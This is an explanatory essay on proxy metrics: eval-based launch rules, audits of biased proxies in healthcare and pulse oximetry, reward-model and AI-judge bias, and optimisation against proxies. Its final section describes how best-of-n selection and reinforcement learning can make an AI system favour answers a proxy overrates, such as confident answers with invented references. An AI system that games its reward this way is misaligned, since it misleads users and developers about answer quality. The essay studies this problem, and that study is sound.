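The textbook has a fragile segment only because of treatment-effect heterogeneity: it helps most pupils and harms the rest, and the quiz measures both effects correctly. The flashcards have no fragile segments, although the quiz is wrong about the minority. Amudala defends the definition on practical grounds, since a company wants to know whether the proxy in a segment supports the decision that is right overall. That question is reasonable, but finding where the proxy fails requires comparing S and Y within the same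 segment.

The Criteo and KuaiRec experiments are simulated. The 50 Criteo experiments are random subsets of one advertising trial, so they all test the same treatment and differ only by chance. The 30 KuaiRec experiments all compare personalised recommendations with random ones. In both datasets the treatment nearly always improved the outcome, so launching it every time without looking at any proxy would have been right in all 50 Criteo experiments and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec experiments, as often as the best proxies were.

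Chance also affects the fragility rates. KuaiRec has only 7,176 users for 30 experiments with five segments each, so the experiments must either be small or reuse the same people. Amudala notes that the method does not correct for multiple comparisons. But pure noise would give a fragility rate of about 50 percent, so noise alone cannot explain a rate of 68 percent.

Another possible cause is that the paper segments users by how active they are. If activity includes what people did during the experiment, better recommendations move some of them into more active segments. Comparing only equally active people then hides much of the benefit, or even reverses it, for the same reason that comparing pupils with equal quiz results can mislead. This would explain how the best proxies could rise overall in all 30 experiments but fail to rise in most segments.

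### Proxies that Meta rejected

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checks that Meta uses before it relies on a proxy. Analysts check whether the people with known outcomes resemble the target population, whether S matches Y for individuals, whether S and Y lead to the same aggregate conclusion, and whether their relationship is stable across experiments or other settings. The individual and aggregate checks can be run separately for each segment. Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential information but preserved their relative sizes.

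Four of the six applications the paper describes ended with a proxy in use. One proxy was a model that predicts whether customers will fail to pay, an outcome that otherwise takes more than 60 days to observe. The model was imprecise for individuals, but across 27 treatment arms in 22 experiments, its estimated effects had an R² of 0.82 with the actual effects, and the signs agreed in 23 arms. Meta accepted the model for deciding whether a change helps or harms, but not for measuring by how much. This use still carries some risk, since the signs disagreed in four arms. The two estimates in each arm also came from the same users, so shared noise may have raised the R².

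In the other two applications, Meta rejected every candidate. One application aimed to estimate how common scams are on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a queue that heavily overrepresented accounts already flagged as suspicious. The three candidates were a larger human review operation and two classifiers based on language models.

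The larger human review agreed well with the experts in the reviewed sample. But after Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble all accounts, the candidates detected only 17, 32 and 30 percent of the scams. They worked on the kind of account reviewers usually see but missed most scams elsewhere. Reweighting also cut the experts' own estimate of the share of accounts that were scams from 31.9 to 3.0 percent. A standard statistical correction that ignored the skewed sample would have given 10.7 percent. The 3.0 percent estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on a few reviewed accounts that resemble the rest of the platform.

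The other rejected group of proxies was meant to stand in for a measure of advertising quality that Meta has only in anonymised form. A team wanted user-level data to train a model that would choose different treatments for different users, so the proxy had to be accurate about differences between users, not just on average. Rejecting these proxies stopped Meta from deploying a model trained on biased outcomes.

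### When an offline test can replace an A/B test

Developers of AI products often judge a change by an eval, a set of tasks on which they score the system without involving users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a good eval result justifies releasing a change without an A/B test. His running example is an AI customer support agent. The proxy, S, is the share of replies that correctly resolve a customer's problem according to the eval. The true objective, Y, is the share of problems resolved without the customer needing a human or coming back within seven days.

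Schultzberg argues that an eval's value depends on whether a change's effect on S predicts its effect on Y, which is the trial-level association that medical meta-analyses measure. Developers usually check whether the eval agrees with people about single answers or ranks different models as people do, but he argues that neither matters directly. He proves that the trial-level association is independent of the Prentice criterion within each experiment. Four invented apps, built like those in his proof, show why.

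| Effect on quiz score | Conversation points per quiz point | Effect on conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each app affects conversation only through the quiz score, and nothing else influences both, so the Prentice criterion holds exactly in all four experiments. But an app that raises quiz scores by 2 points is as likely to harm conversation as one that raises them by 1, because the effect of each extra point on conversation differs between apps and can't be inferred from the quiz score.

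The reverse is also possible. Suppose each app adds some number of points to every pupil's quiz score and the same number to her conversation score, and the two scores are otherwise unrelated. The effect on the quiz then predicts the effect on conversation perfectly. Yet among pupils with equal quiz scores, those with the app have higher conversation scores, so the Prentice criterion fails in every experiment.

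### How noise hides a good proxy

Measuring the trial-level association requires a log of past changes with both an eval result and an A/B test. Both contain error. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 between changes, and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 = 0.8 of the observed variance is real. The true effects on resolved problems have a variance of only 0.09, and measurement error adds another 0.09, so half of the observed variance is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the log will show

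0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Measurement error lowers the estimated R², which could lead a team to discard a good eval. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects this well on average, but not precisely. In simulated logs of 200 past changes, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much error as real variation, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by only 0.03 on average, but its typical error in a single log was still 0.17.

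This calculation assumes that the errors in S and Y are unrelated, which is plausible if the eval uses its own tasks and the A/B test uses live customers. If a team scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, the same chance differences affect both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5 and the true R² was 0.6, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98.

### Ship, test or kill

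Schultzberg turns the association into a decision rule with three outcomes. Given the eval result, a team ships a change if the probability of a zero or negative effect on Y is at most 10 percent, drops it if the probability of a positive effect is at most 10 percent, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

In the example, the average change improves the eval by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. If effects follow a normal distribution, the best prediction for a change with an observed eval gain of x is

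predicted effect on Y = 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.216 around the prediction. For a 90 percent chance that the true effect is positive, the prediction has to be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. This happens when x is at least 2.94, so the team ships above that threshold. The same reasoning gives a threshold of −3.02 for dropping a change. The rule ships 14 percent of changes, drops 6 percent and sends the other 80 percent to an A/B test.

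The shipping threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect used in medical meta-analysis. The threshold rises to 4.84 points if the true R² is 0.3, in which case fewer than 3 percent of changes ship. It rises to 5.18 points if R² stays at 0.6 but the eval's standard error doubles from 1 to 2 points.

The 10 percent risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold, so the average risk among shipped changes is lower, about 5 percent. A team that revises a change repeatedly and stops as soon as it passes will ship more changes near the threshold, which moves its average risk closer to 10 percent. The team also has to estimate the relationship from its log. In simulations with a target risk of 5 percent, the actual rate of harmful or useless launches exceeded the target for 20 percent of logs with 100 past changes and 6 percent of logs with 400.

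Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 changes of headline, the corrected R² was 0.023. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so no change could qualify. Measurement error cannot explain the weak relationship, because most of the variation in both measures was real. But a headline can attract clicks by withholding information, so clarity was never a promising proxy for clicks. The result shows that the rule blocks decisions based on a bad proxy, but it is not evidence that evals designed to match their objective usually fail.

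### A judge that is less accurate about one arm

Many evaluations use an AI judge. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good answers and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad ones, and a change raises the share of good answers from 63 to 65 percent. If the judge is equally accurate in both arms, the share of answers it passes rises from 58.55 to 60.25 percent. The measured gain is 1.7 percentage points instead of 2, but still positive. If the measured effect of every change shrinks by the same factor, the trial-level R² is unaffected.

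Now suppose the judge passes only 87 percent of good answers from the changed system, perhaps because their style is less like its own. It then passes

0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent,

which is 0.25 points lower than before the change. A judge that is 3 points less sensitive to one arm has turned a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss. Running more tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

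The remedy is to have people label answers from both arms and estimate the judge's accuracy in each. If a team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between arms, a measured effect of −0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. The same judge could also be a good proxy for small edits to the instructions but a bad one for replacements of the underlying model, which are more likely to change the style of answers.

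### Pooling kinds of change

A company's log usually mixes many kinds of change. Schultzberg shows that this can create an association between effects on the eval and effects on the outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose half of the changes are of one kind, whose effects average −3 on both the eval and the outcome, and half are of another, whose effects average +3 on both. Within each kind, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is zero.

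In the pooled log, every change is on average 3 points away from the overall mean of zero in the direction of its class. This adds 3² = 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so

pooled R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The eval result indicates only which class a change belongs to, so a team that already knows its changes are in the second class can't use the eval to tell which of them are better. Validating a benchmark by comparing very different AI models has the same weakness if developers then use the benchmark to judge small changes to one model.

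Pooling classes does harm even when the proxy has a real association with the true objective in one of them. In a simulation with R² of 0.72 in one class and 0.02 in the other, the pooled value was 0.27. Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to the weaker class with a target risk of 5 percent. Under that rule, 9.8 percent of changes shipped, and 10.6 percent of those were harmful or useless. A rule fitted to the weaker class alone would have required more than 13.5 points to ship a change, so every change would have gone to an A/B test.

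He therefore advises teams to define the classes before looking at the association. They can check the definition by comparing slopes between classes, but only for differences they have recorded. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weak relationship between S and Y. The estimated R² for the whole log was nearly correct, 0.34 against a true 0.33, yet 26 percent of shipped changes were harmful or useless when the target was 10 percent, because an accurate average association does not make the rule accurate for the particular changes it ships.

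### Why the rule needs random audits

Once a team uses such a rule, it stops collecting some of the evidence that justified the rule. In the support agent example, the team runs A/B tests only on changes with eval gains between −3.02 and 2.94 points, so it has no outcome data to show whether changes with larger gains have stopped helping customers. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0 to 100 percent.

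He simulated a failure of this kind. From the seventh period on, increasing the true eval gain beyond 2 points made the outcome slightly worse, as could happen if developers learned to raise eval scores without helping customers. The simulated team considered 150 changes in each period and shipped about 19. The share of shipped changes that were harmful or useless rose to 31 percent, three times the promised limit. Because eval results are noisy, a few of the affected changes still went to A/B tests, but a statistical monitor on those tests detected the failure in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

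Audits solve this by A/B testing a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship anyway. The sample is representative of all shipped changes, so the team can compare its average effect with the predicted one, which is +0.38 points in the example. When the team audited 40 percent of shipped changes, the same kind of monitor detected the failure in 96 percent of simulations, typically three or four periods after it began. The team then returned to testing every change, which cut the number of bad launches after the failure from 59 to 23 per simulation.

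Auditing 40 percent of shipped changes means auditing fewer than 6 percent of all changes, because only 14 percent ship. The audits don't delay launches, because the team can release a change to most users and keep a small group on the old version. A lower audit rate also works, but the team would take longer to detect a failure.

Detecting a failure that affects only some users takes more audits. If an A/B test measures the average effect on Y with a standard error of 0.3 points, the standard error for a group that makes up a fifth of users is about 0.67 points, which is larger than the gain the team expects. The team would have to average about 45 audits to reduce the group's standard error to 0.1 points.

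## Audits that compare a proxy with the truth group by group

Checking a proxy in a small group of users takes many A/B tests. An audit is quicker if a company can measure both the proxy S and the objective Y for some people, because analysts only have to compare the two within each group. The comparison shows whether the same value of S corresponds to the same average Y in every group.

### Differential measurement error

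A proxy has differential measurement error if people with the same true value get different proxy values, on average, depending on their group:

E[S | Y = y, X = a] ≠ E[S | Y = y, X = b].

Suppose the Spanish teacher has 20 places on an exchange trip for her best speakers and chooses by quiz score. Pupils who hear Spanish at home often can't spell what they say, so they score 3 points lower on the quiz than other pupils who speak equally well. Each cell of the table contains ten pupils.

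| | Weak speakers (conversation score 4) | Strong speakers (conversation score 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish at home | Quiz score 3 | Quiz score 5 |
| No Spanish at home | Quiz score 6 | Quiz score 8 |

Within each group, the quiz ranks pupils perfectly. But the 20 highest scores all belong to pupils without Spanish at home, so the teacher takes ten weak speakers on the trip and leaves ten strong ones behind. If she had correlated the quiz with conversation in each group, she would have found a correlation of 1 in both. The correlation across all pupils is only 0.55.

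The same error would not bias the result of a randomised trial of an app. Both arms would contain the same mix of pupils, so the 3-point shortfall would cancel when she subtracted one average from the other. The error would matter in a trial only if its size depended on the intervention, as when an AI judge is less accurate about one arm of an experiment.

### Health spending as a proxy for health need

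American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of these algorithms, which predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year. The objective was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and spending was the proxy for need.

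The audit used the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital, with health measured by each patient's number of active chronic conditions. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

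The algorithm predicted spending well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an audit of only the spending predictions would have found little wrong. But spending understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients' needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Possible reasons include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

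Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained three new algorithms on the same patients, without using race, each to predict a different outcome.

| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Black share of patients in the top 3 percent |
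|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although the three algorithms used the same information about each patient. The manufacturer repeated the audit on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A score that Obermeyer and colleagues worked on with the manufacturer, which combined predicted health with predicted spending, cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

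The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. A condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients who see doctors less often tend to have fewer conditions on record. If this affects Black patients more, the audit underestimated the gap.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors can check its reading by taking blood from an artery, which is slower and more painful. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, the first reports that oximeters perform worse on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago.

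*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) was the first large comparison to attract wide attention. It paired oximeter readings with arterial measurements taken within ten minutes. For oximeter readings of 92 to 96 percent, which would reassure many doctors, the researchers counted how often the arterial measurement was below 88 percent, which is dangerously low.

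| Patients | Dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading, Black patients | Dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

These figures show that the same reading was less reassuring for a Black patient. They don't show by themselves that the device has differential measurement error, because they compare the true values of patients with the same reading. Testing for that error means comparing the readings of patients with the same true value.

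Suppose an oximeter misses 10 percent of patients with low oxygen in each of two groups and never raises a false alarm. In one group, 100 of 1,000 patients have low oxygen, so 910 get a normal reading and 10 of those (1.1 percent) have low oxygen. In the other group, 300 of 1,000 have low oxygen, so 730 get a normal reading and 30 of those (4.1 percent) have low oxygen. Missed cases are nearly four times as common among normal readings in the second group, although the oximeter misses the same share of low-oxygen patients in both.

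A study in The BMJ makes this explanation less likely because it measured the error directly. HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) reports that the researchers tested five fingertip oximeters on more than 900 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units and compared more than 11,000 measurements with arterial blood. They measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on recorded race, which is only a proxy. All five devices gave higher readings for patients with darker skin, by an average of up to 1.5 percentage points, and missed more cases of low oxygen as skin tone darkened.

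Even an average error of 1.5 points can affect care, because doctors and patients act on thresholds. The study used a reading of 92 percent or lower as the threshold for going to an emergency department. A patient with a true value of 91 percent whose device reads 1.5 points too high would see 92.5 percent and might stay at home.

The error may also affect diagnoses that rely partly on oximeters. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4 percent. In two American cohorts, the share of disturbances that met this criterion was about 20 percent lower in Black participants than in White ones, according to HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026). A criterion based on heart rate detected events at similar rates in both groups. Oximeter error could explain this, but only if the error grows as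 oxygen falls, because a reading that was always 1.5 points too high would still show the correct fall. The comparison used airflow and heart rate, not arterial blood, so it can't rule out real differences in how far oxygen falls.

American regulators have been slow to act on this evidence. The FDA warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation and other factors can make pulse oximeters inaccurate. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists two public meetings, a discussion paper and two of the agency's own studies before it published draft guidance in January 2025. The draft recommends how manufacturers should test and label the devices. MedTech Dive reports that it also asks makers of oximeters already on the market to check whether their devices work equally well across skin tones, and that the agency plans to publish a list of devices labelled as doing so.

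FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and even the final version would be non-binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The existing guidance, from 2013, already encouraged manufacturers to test devices on people with different skin tones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour in the public summaries of devices the FDA had cleared. Sleep Review reports that 25 percent of summaries since 2016 contained at least one of these terms, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary, but buyers can't tell which ones did.

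### When nobody can observe the objective

Both of these audits had a fairly good measure of the truth. A law school that wants to admit students who will thrive has only partial measures, such as grades. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for this situation. The analyst chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which would be reasonable to predict, and an impermissible one, such as race. The algorithm should predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

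Psychologists call this requirement discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression. The quiz in the exchange trip example fails this requirement. It perfectly separates pupils who hear Spanish at home from those who don't, but a randomly chosen strong speaker outscores a randomly chosen weak speaker only 75 percent of the time.

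Coston's test with several permissible outcomes works as follows:

1. For each outcome, fit a separate curve that converts the algorithm's score into a probability.
2. For each person and outcome, calculate a loss, which is larger the less probability the curve gave to what actually happened.
3. Rank the losses for each person, and test whether the impermissible outcome tends to have a higher loss than the permissible ones.

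If it does, the algorithm passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from an entrance exam and earlier grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7 percent of students. It did not pass for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91 percent. A version trained to conceal race did not pass either, although the correlation between its predictions and race was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original.

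The result for race is weaker evidence than it seems. Because 93 percent of the students in the data were White, even a score that contained no information would seem to predict race better than grades. The curve fitted to such a score would give every student a 93 percent probability of being White and a 50 percent probability of above-median first-year grades. With the logarithmic loss in Coston's example, White students would have a loss of 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. Averaged over all students, the losses would be 0.25 and 0.69.

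Coston argues that fitting a separate curve for each outcome removes distortions caused by how common the outcomes are, but it does not remove this one. The test therefore can't show whether the attempt to conceal race worked.

Another of Coston's figures gives better grounds for concern about the original model, because it does not depend on how common each outcome is. The model gave a randomly chosen White student a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen non-White student 89 percent of the time, but it scored a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time.

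Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The result for race was borderline, with a P value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS was valid, because re-arrest may be a poor measure of reoffending. Police don't detect every crime, and they may arrest members of some groups more often for the same behaviour. The test can't detect differential measurement error in an outcome that the analyst has accepted as permissible. For example, if a hospital accepted spending as a permissible outcome, the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited could pass.

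### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is accurate on a pair of answers if it gives a higher score to the one that people prefer. It can fail a group of users by being less accurate on pairs written in their language or dialect, or by giving those answers lower scores than answers with the same content in another language or dialect. The second failure is called differential measurement error.

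*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested for both. The researchers compared texts in White Mainstream English with versions in African American Language, using both machine translations and human-written texts. On the African American Language texts, reward models were about 4 percentage points less accurate on average, and they often gave these texts lower scores than the mainstream versions. The lower scores could do more harm than the loss of accuracy if a developer uses the model to choose between answers in different dialects, just as the quiz failed when the teacher used it to choose between groups.

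*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models in 23 languages on chat, safety, reasoning and translation tasks. The models performed substantially worse in other languages than in English, and they could rank the same two answers differently depending on the language. They tended to do better in languages with a lot of available text.

Benchmarks like these usually translate existing answers and keep the original human verdicts. If the translation makes the better answer clumsy, the verdict may no longer be right, and a reward model that disagrees with it will be marked wrong. *M-RewardBench* found that better translations led to better performance, so some of the gap probably comes from the translations. Texts that people originally wrote in the language or dialect, with new verdicts from its speakers, would provide stronger evidence.

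Researchers can detect some errors without knowing which answer is right. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu (2025) gave AI judges equivalent material in 25 languages and measured whether their verdicts agreed. Agreement was weak, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and especially poor in languages with little training data. If the translations are faithful and verdicts on the same content conflict, at least one must be wrong, but this check can miss errors that a judge repeats in every language.

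*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores for expert-written texts from different academic fields. Every reward model's scores showed statistically significant differences between groups, though the differences tended to be smaller for models that did well on standard benchmarks. These differences are evidence of measurement error only if the texts were equally good in each field, which the comparison assumes.

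Judges' accuracy also varies between tasks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports Youden's J, the share of good answers that a judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The average was 0.41 for judging which of two chat answers people preferred, but only 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. A judge that passed 60 percent of correct programs and 55 percent of incorrect ones would have a J of 0.05.

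### Errors and real disagreements

So far we have assumed that each case has one true value. This is reasonable for blood oxygen, but two groups of users may want different things from an AI system. A reward model that matches one group's preferences less well may be making errors, or it may be reflecting the other group's preferences where the two disagree.

An audit can separate the two if both groups judge the same pairs of answers. Suppose they judge 100 pairs, agree on 80, and disagree on the other 20.

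| | Pairs | Reward model matches group A | Reward model matches group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups agree | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| The groups disagree | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 74 |

The reward model seems 12 points less accurate for group B, but the whole gap comes from pairs where the groups disagree. When the groups agree, the model makes the same ten errors for both. More training data could reduce those errors, but no single ranking could satisfy both groups on the 20 pairs where they disagree. In practice, people also make careless choices, so researchers need several judgments from each group on every pair to distinguish real disagreement from noise.

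*Rejected Dialects* measured the gap in accuracy by changing the dialect of the answers while keeping the original preferences. If people who preferred an answer in one dialect would still prefer it in the other, the gap is due to the reward model. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models give higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user writes in African American Language. Whether this is an error depends on which kind of reply those users want, which may vary among them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) studied differences of opinion on controversial topics and found that reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly.

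Ordinary preference data often can't separate the two explanations, because people judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are also more likely to prefer answers full of technical terms.

Suppose experts write 80 percent of the specialised questions and prefer the technical answer 90 percent of the time, while other users prefer it 20 percent of the time. The technical answer then wins 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 percent of comparisons. A reward model trained on this data would favour technical answers to specialised questions, which would be wrong for most non-experts. If researchers assigned the same questions at random to equal numbers of experts and other users, the technical answer would win only 55 percent of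 comparisons.

Random assignment removes the link between who asks and what they ask, but the 55 percent figure still describes neither group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend estimating preferences separately for users with different characteristics. A reward model can apply these estimates only if it has some information about the user, and a developer has to decide what to do when that information is missing.

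### Calibrating a judge and checking what is left over

Trusted labels are expensive, so developers want to know how few they need. Landesberg and Narayan's Causal Judge Evaluation uses a small number of trusted labels to correct an AI judge, then tests whether the correction still works elsewhere. The method adapts the surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term ones.

1. Have the judge score a large number of answers from one system, and obtain trusted labels Y for a small random sample.
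2. Use the sample to fit a function f(S, X) that converts the judge's score into an expected label. X can include features such as the length of the answer, since judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.
3. Have the judge score answers from a new system, and use the average of f(S, X) to estimate the new system's quality.
4. Obtain trusted labels for about 50 to 200 of the new system's answers, and test whether the average residual, Y − f(S, X), is zero.

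The last step works because

average Y − average f(S, X) = average residual.

If the average residual is zero, the estimate of the new system's average quality is unbiased. If not, the developer has to recalibrate with labels from the new system or stop claiming to know its quality. Developers can run the same test for a new period or a particular group of users.

This requirement is weaker than the Prentice criterion because it allows people or answers with the same score to have different expected outcomes under different systems, as long as the differences average to zero. Like other pooled tests, it can therefore miss errors that cancel across groups. If the judge underrates answers for 80 percent of users by 0.05 and overrates them for the other 20 percent by 0.20, the average residual is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.

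Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that passing the test does not guarantee accuracy within subgroups. They suggest dividing the residuals into ten bins and checking each one, which can reveal errors that cancel overall. But if the bins depend only on the judge's score and both groups of users have the same distribution of scores, the errors will also cancel within each bin, so the developer has to compare the groups directly.

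Auditing each group separately requires more labels. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting an average error of 0.05 in a group with 80 percent power takes about 200 labels from that group. A random audit of 200 answers would include only about 40 from a group that makes up a fifth of users. That is enough to detect the error of 0.20 in the example, but usually not an error of 0.05.

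### The test on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous AI models. Five systems answered every prompt. The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the trusted labels were scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. Landesberg and Narayan used the first system, based on Llama 3.3 70B, to calibrate the judge. The other four were an identical copy, a larger model, a version with different instructions and a version designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers.

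The judge's raw scores were fairly good for ranking systems but unreliable for estimating how good each one was. They put 90.9 percent of pairs of systems in the right order, and calibration that accounted for answer length raised this to 94.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals for quality never contained the true value when they were based on raw scores, but those from the recommended calibration method contained it about 95 percent of the time.

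The copy, the larger model and the version with different instructions all passed the residual test. The unhelpful system failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge greatly overrated it. All five systems received the same prompts, so the difference in answers alone changed what a given score meant.

Landesberg and Narayan state that this error did not affect the ranking, because the unhelpful system's corrected value of about 0.48 was still well below the others' values of about 0.75. But if 0.48 is the value after subtracting 0.31, the uncorrected value was 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful system first. The high accuracy of the rankings suggests that 0.48 was the uncorrected value.

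An error of 0.31 is also easy to detect. A more realistic example is a test in which GPT-4o mini judged its own answers to programming problems. The average residual was −0.065 (P = 0.006), which means the model overrated itself even after calibration.

Calibration can also fail when good answers are more common in one setting than another, even if the judge treats good and bad answers the same way in both. The function f estimates the truth at a given score, which depends on how common good answers are, just as it depended on the rate of low oxygen in the example of the two groups. In one experiment, 51 percent of the test cases were positive. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on samples in which 30 or 70 percent were positive, the estimates were 0.14 too low and 0.14 too high, respectively.

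An older correction, which uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers, stayed nearly unbiased in that experiment. It was less precise when the two samples matched, with a typical error of 0.032 compared with 0.009. A developer who calibrates a judge on one group of users and applies it to another may prefer the older correction, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both groups (no differential measurement error).

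The main test used another model's scores as the "truth", so its results show that a cheap judge can be calibrated to predict a more expensive judge's scores, not that it can predict what people want. If GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 both underrated answers in African American Language by the same amount, the average residual for those answers could be zero, and the audit would miss the bias. Landesberg and Narayan expect developers to use human ratings or business outcomes in practice. Those ratings can reveal a bias against a group only if they don't share it.

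## Experiments that optimise AI systems against a proxy

Goodhart's law becomes a concern when developers use a proxy to train an AI system or select its answers, because doing so changes the answers, and earlier audits may not apply to the new ones.

When a proxy fails for only a few answers or users, optimisation can make the system give everyone more of the answers that the proxy overrates. It can also make the system behave differently towards the users for whom the proxy fails.

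### How a rare overrated answer becomes common

Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the proxy overrates 2 percent of a system's answers, such as confident answers with invented references, and always scores them above the rest. Selection then returns an overrated answer whenever the n answers include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

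Suppose the overrated answers are worthless (Y = 0), while the ordinary answers have quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy ranks them perfectly. The best of n ordinary answers then has an average quality of n/(n + 1).

| Answers generated (n) | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Average quality of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.68 |
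| 64 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.01 |

Quality rises at first because selection finds better ordinary answers, but it peaks at n = 7 and then collapses. A standard accuracy test would give little warning of the collapse, because the proxy correctly ranks 96 percent of random pairs from the original system.

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If β is the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

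average proxy score − β · KL divergence.

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the same rule, although their β is the inverse of this one. Let p be the starting share of overrated answers and g their advantage in score over the rest, which for simplicity all have the same score. The share of overrated answers then grows from p to

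p · e^(g/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(g/β)).

If p is 2 percent, the new share is 5 percent when g/β is 1, 13 percent when it is 2, 53 percent when it is 4 and 89 percent when it is 6. Halving the penalty weight β doubles g/β, so it can raise a fault from 13 percent of answers to 53 percent.

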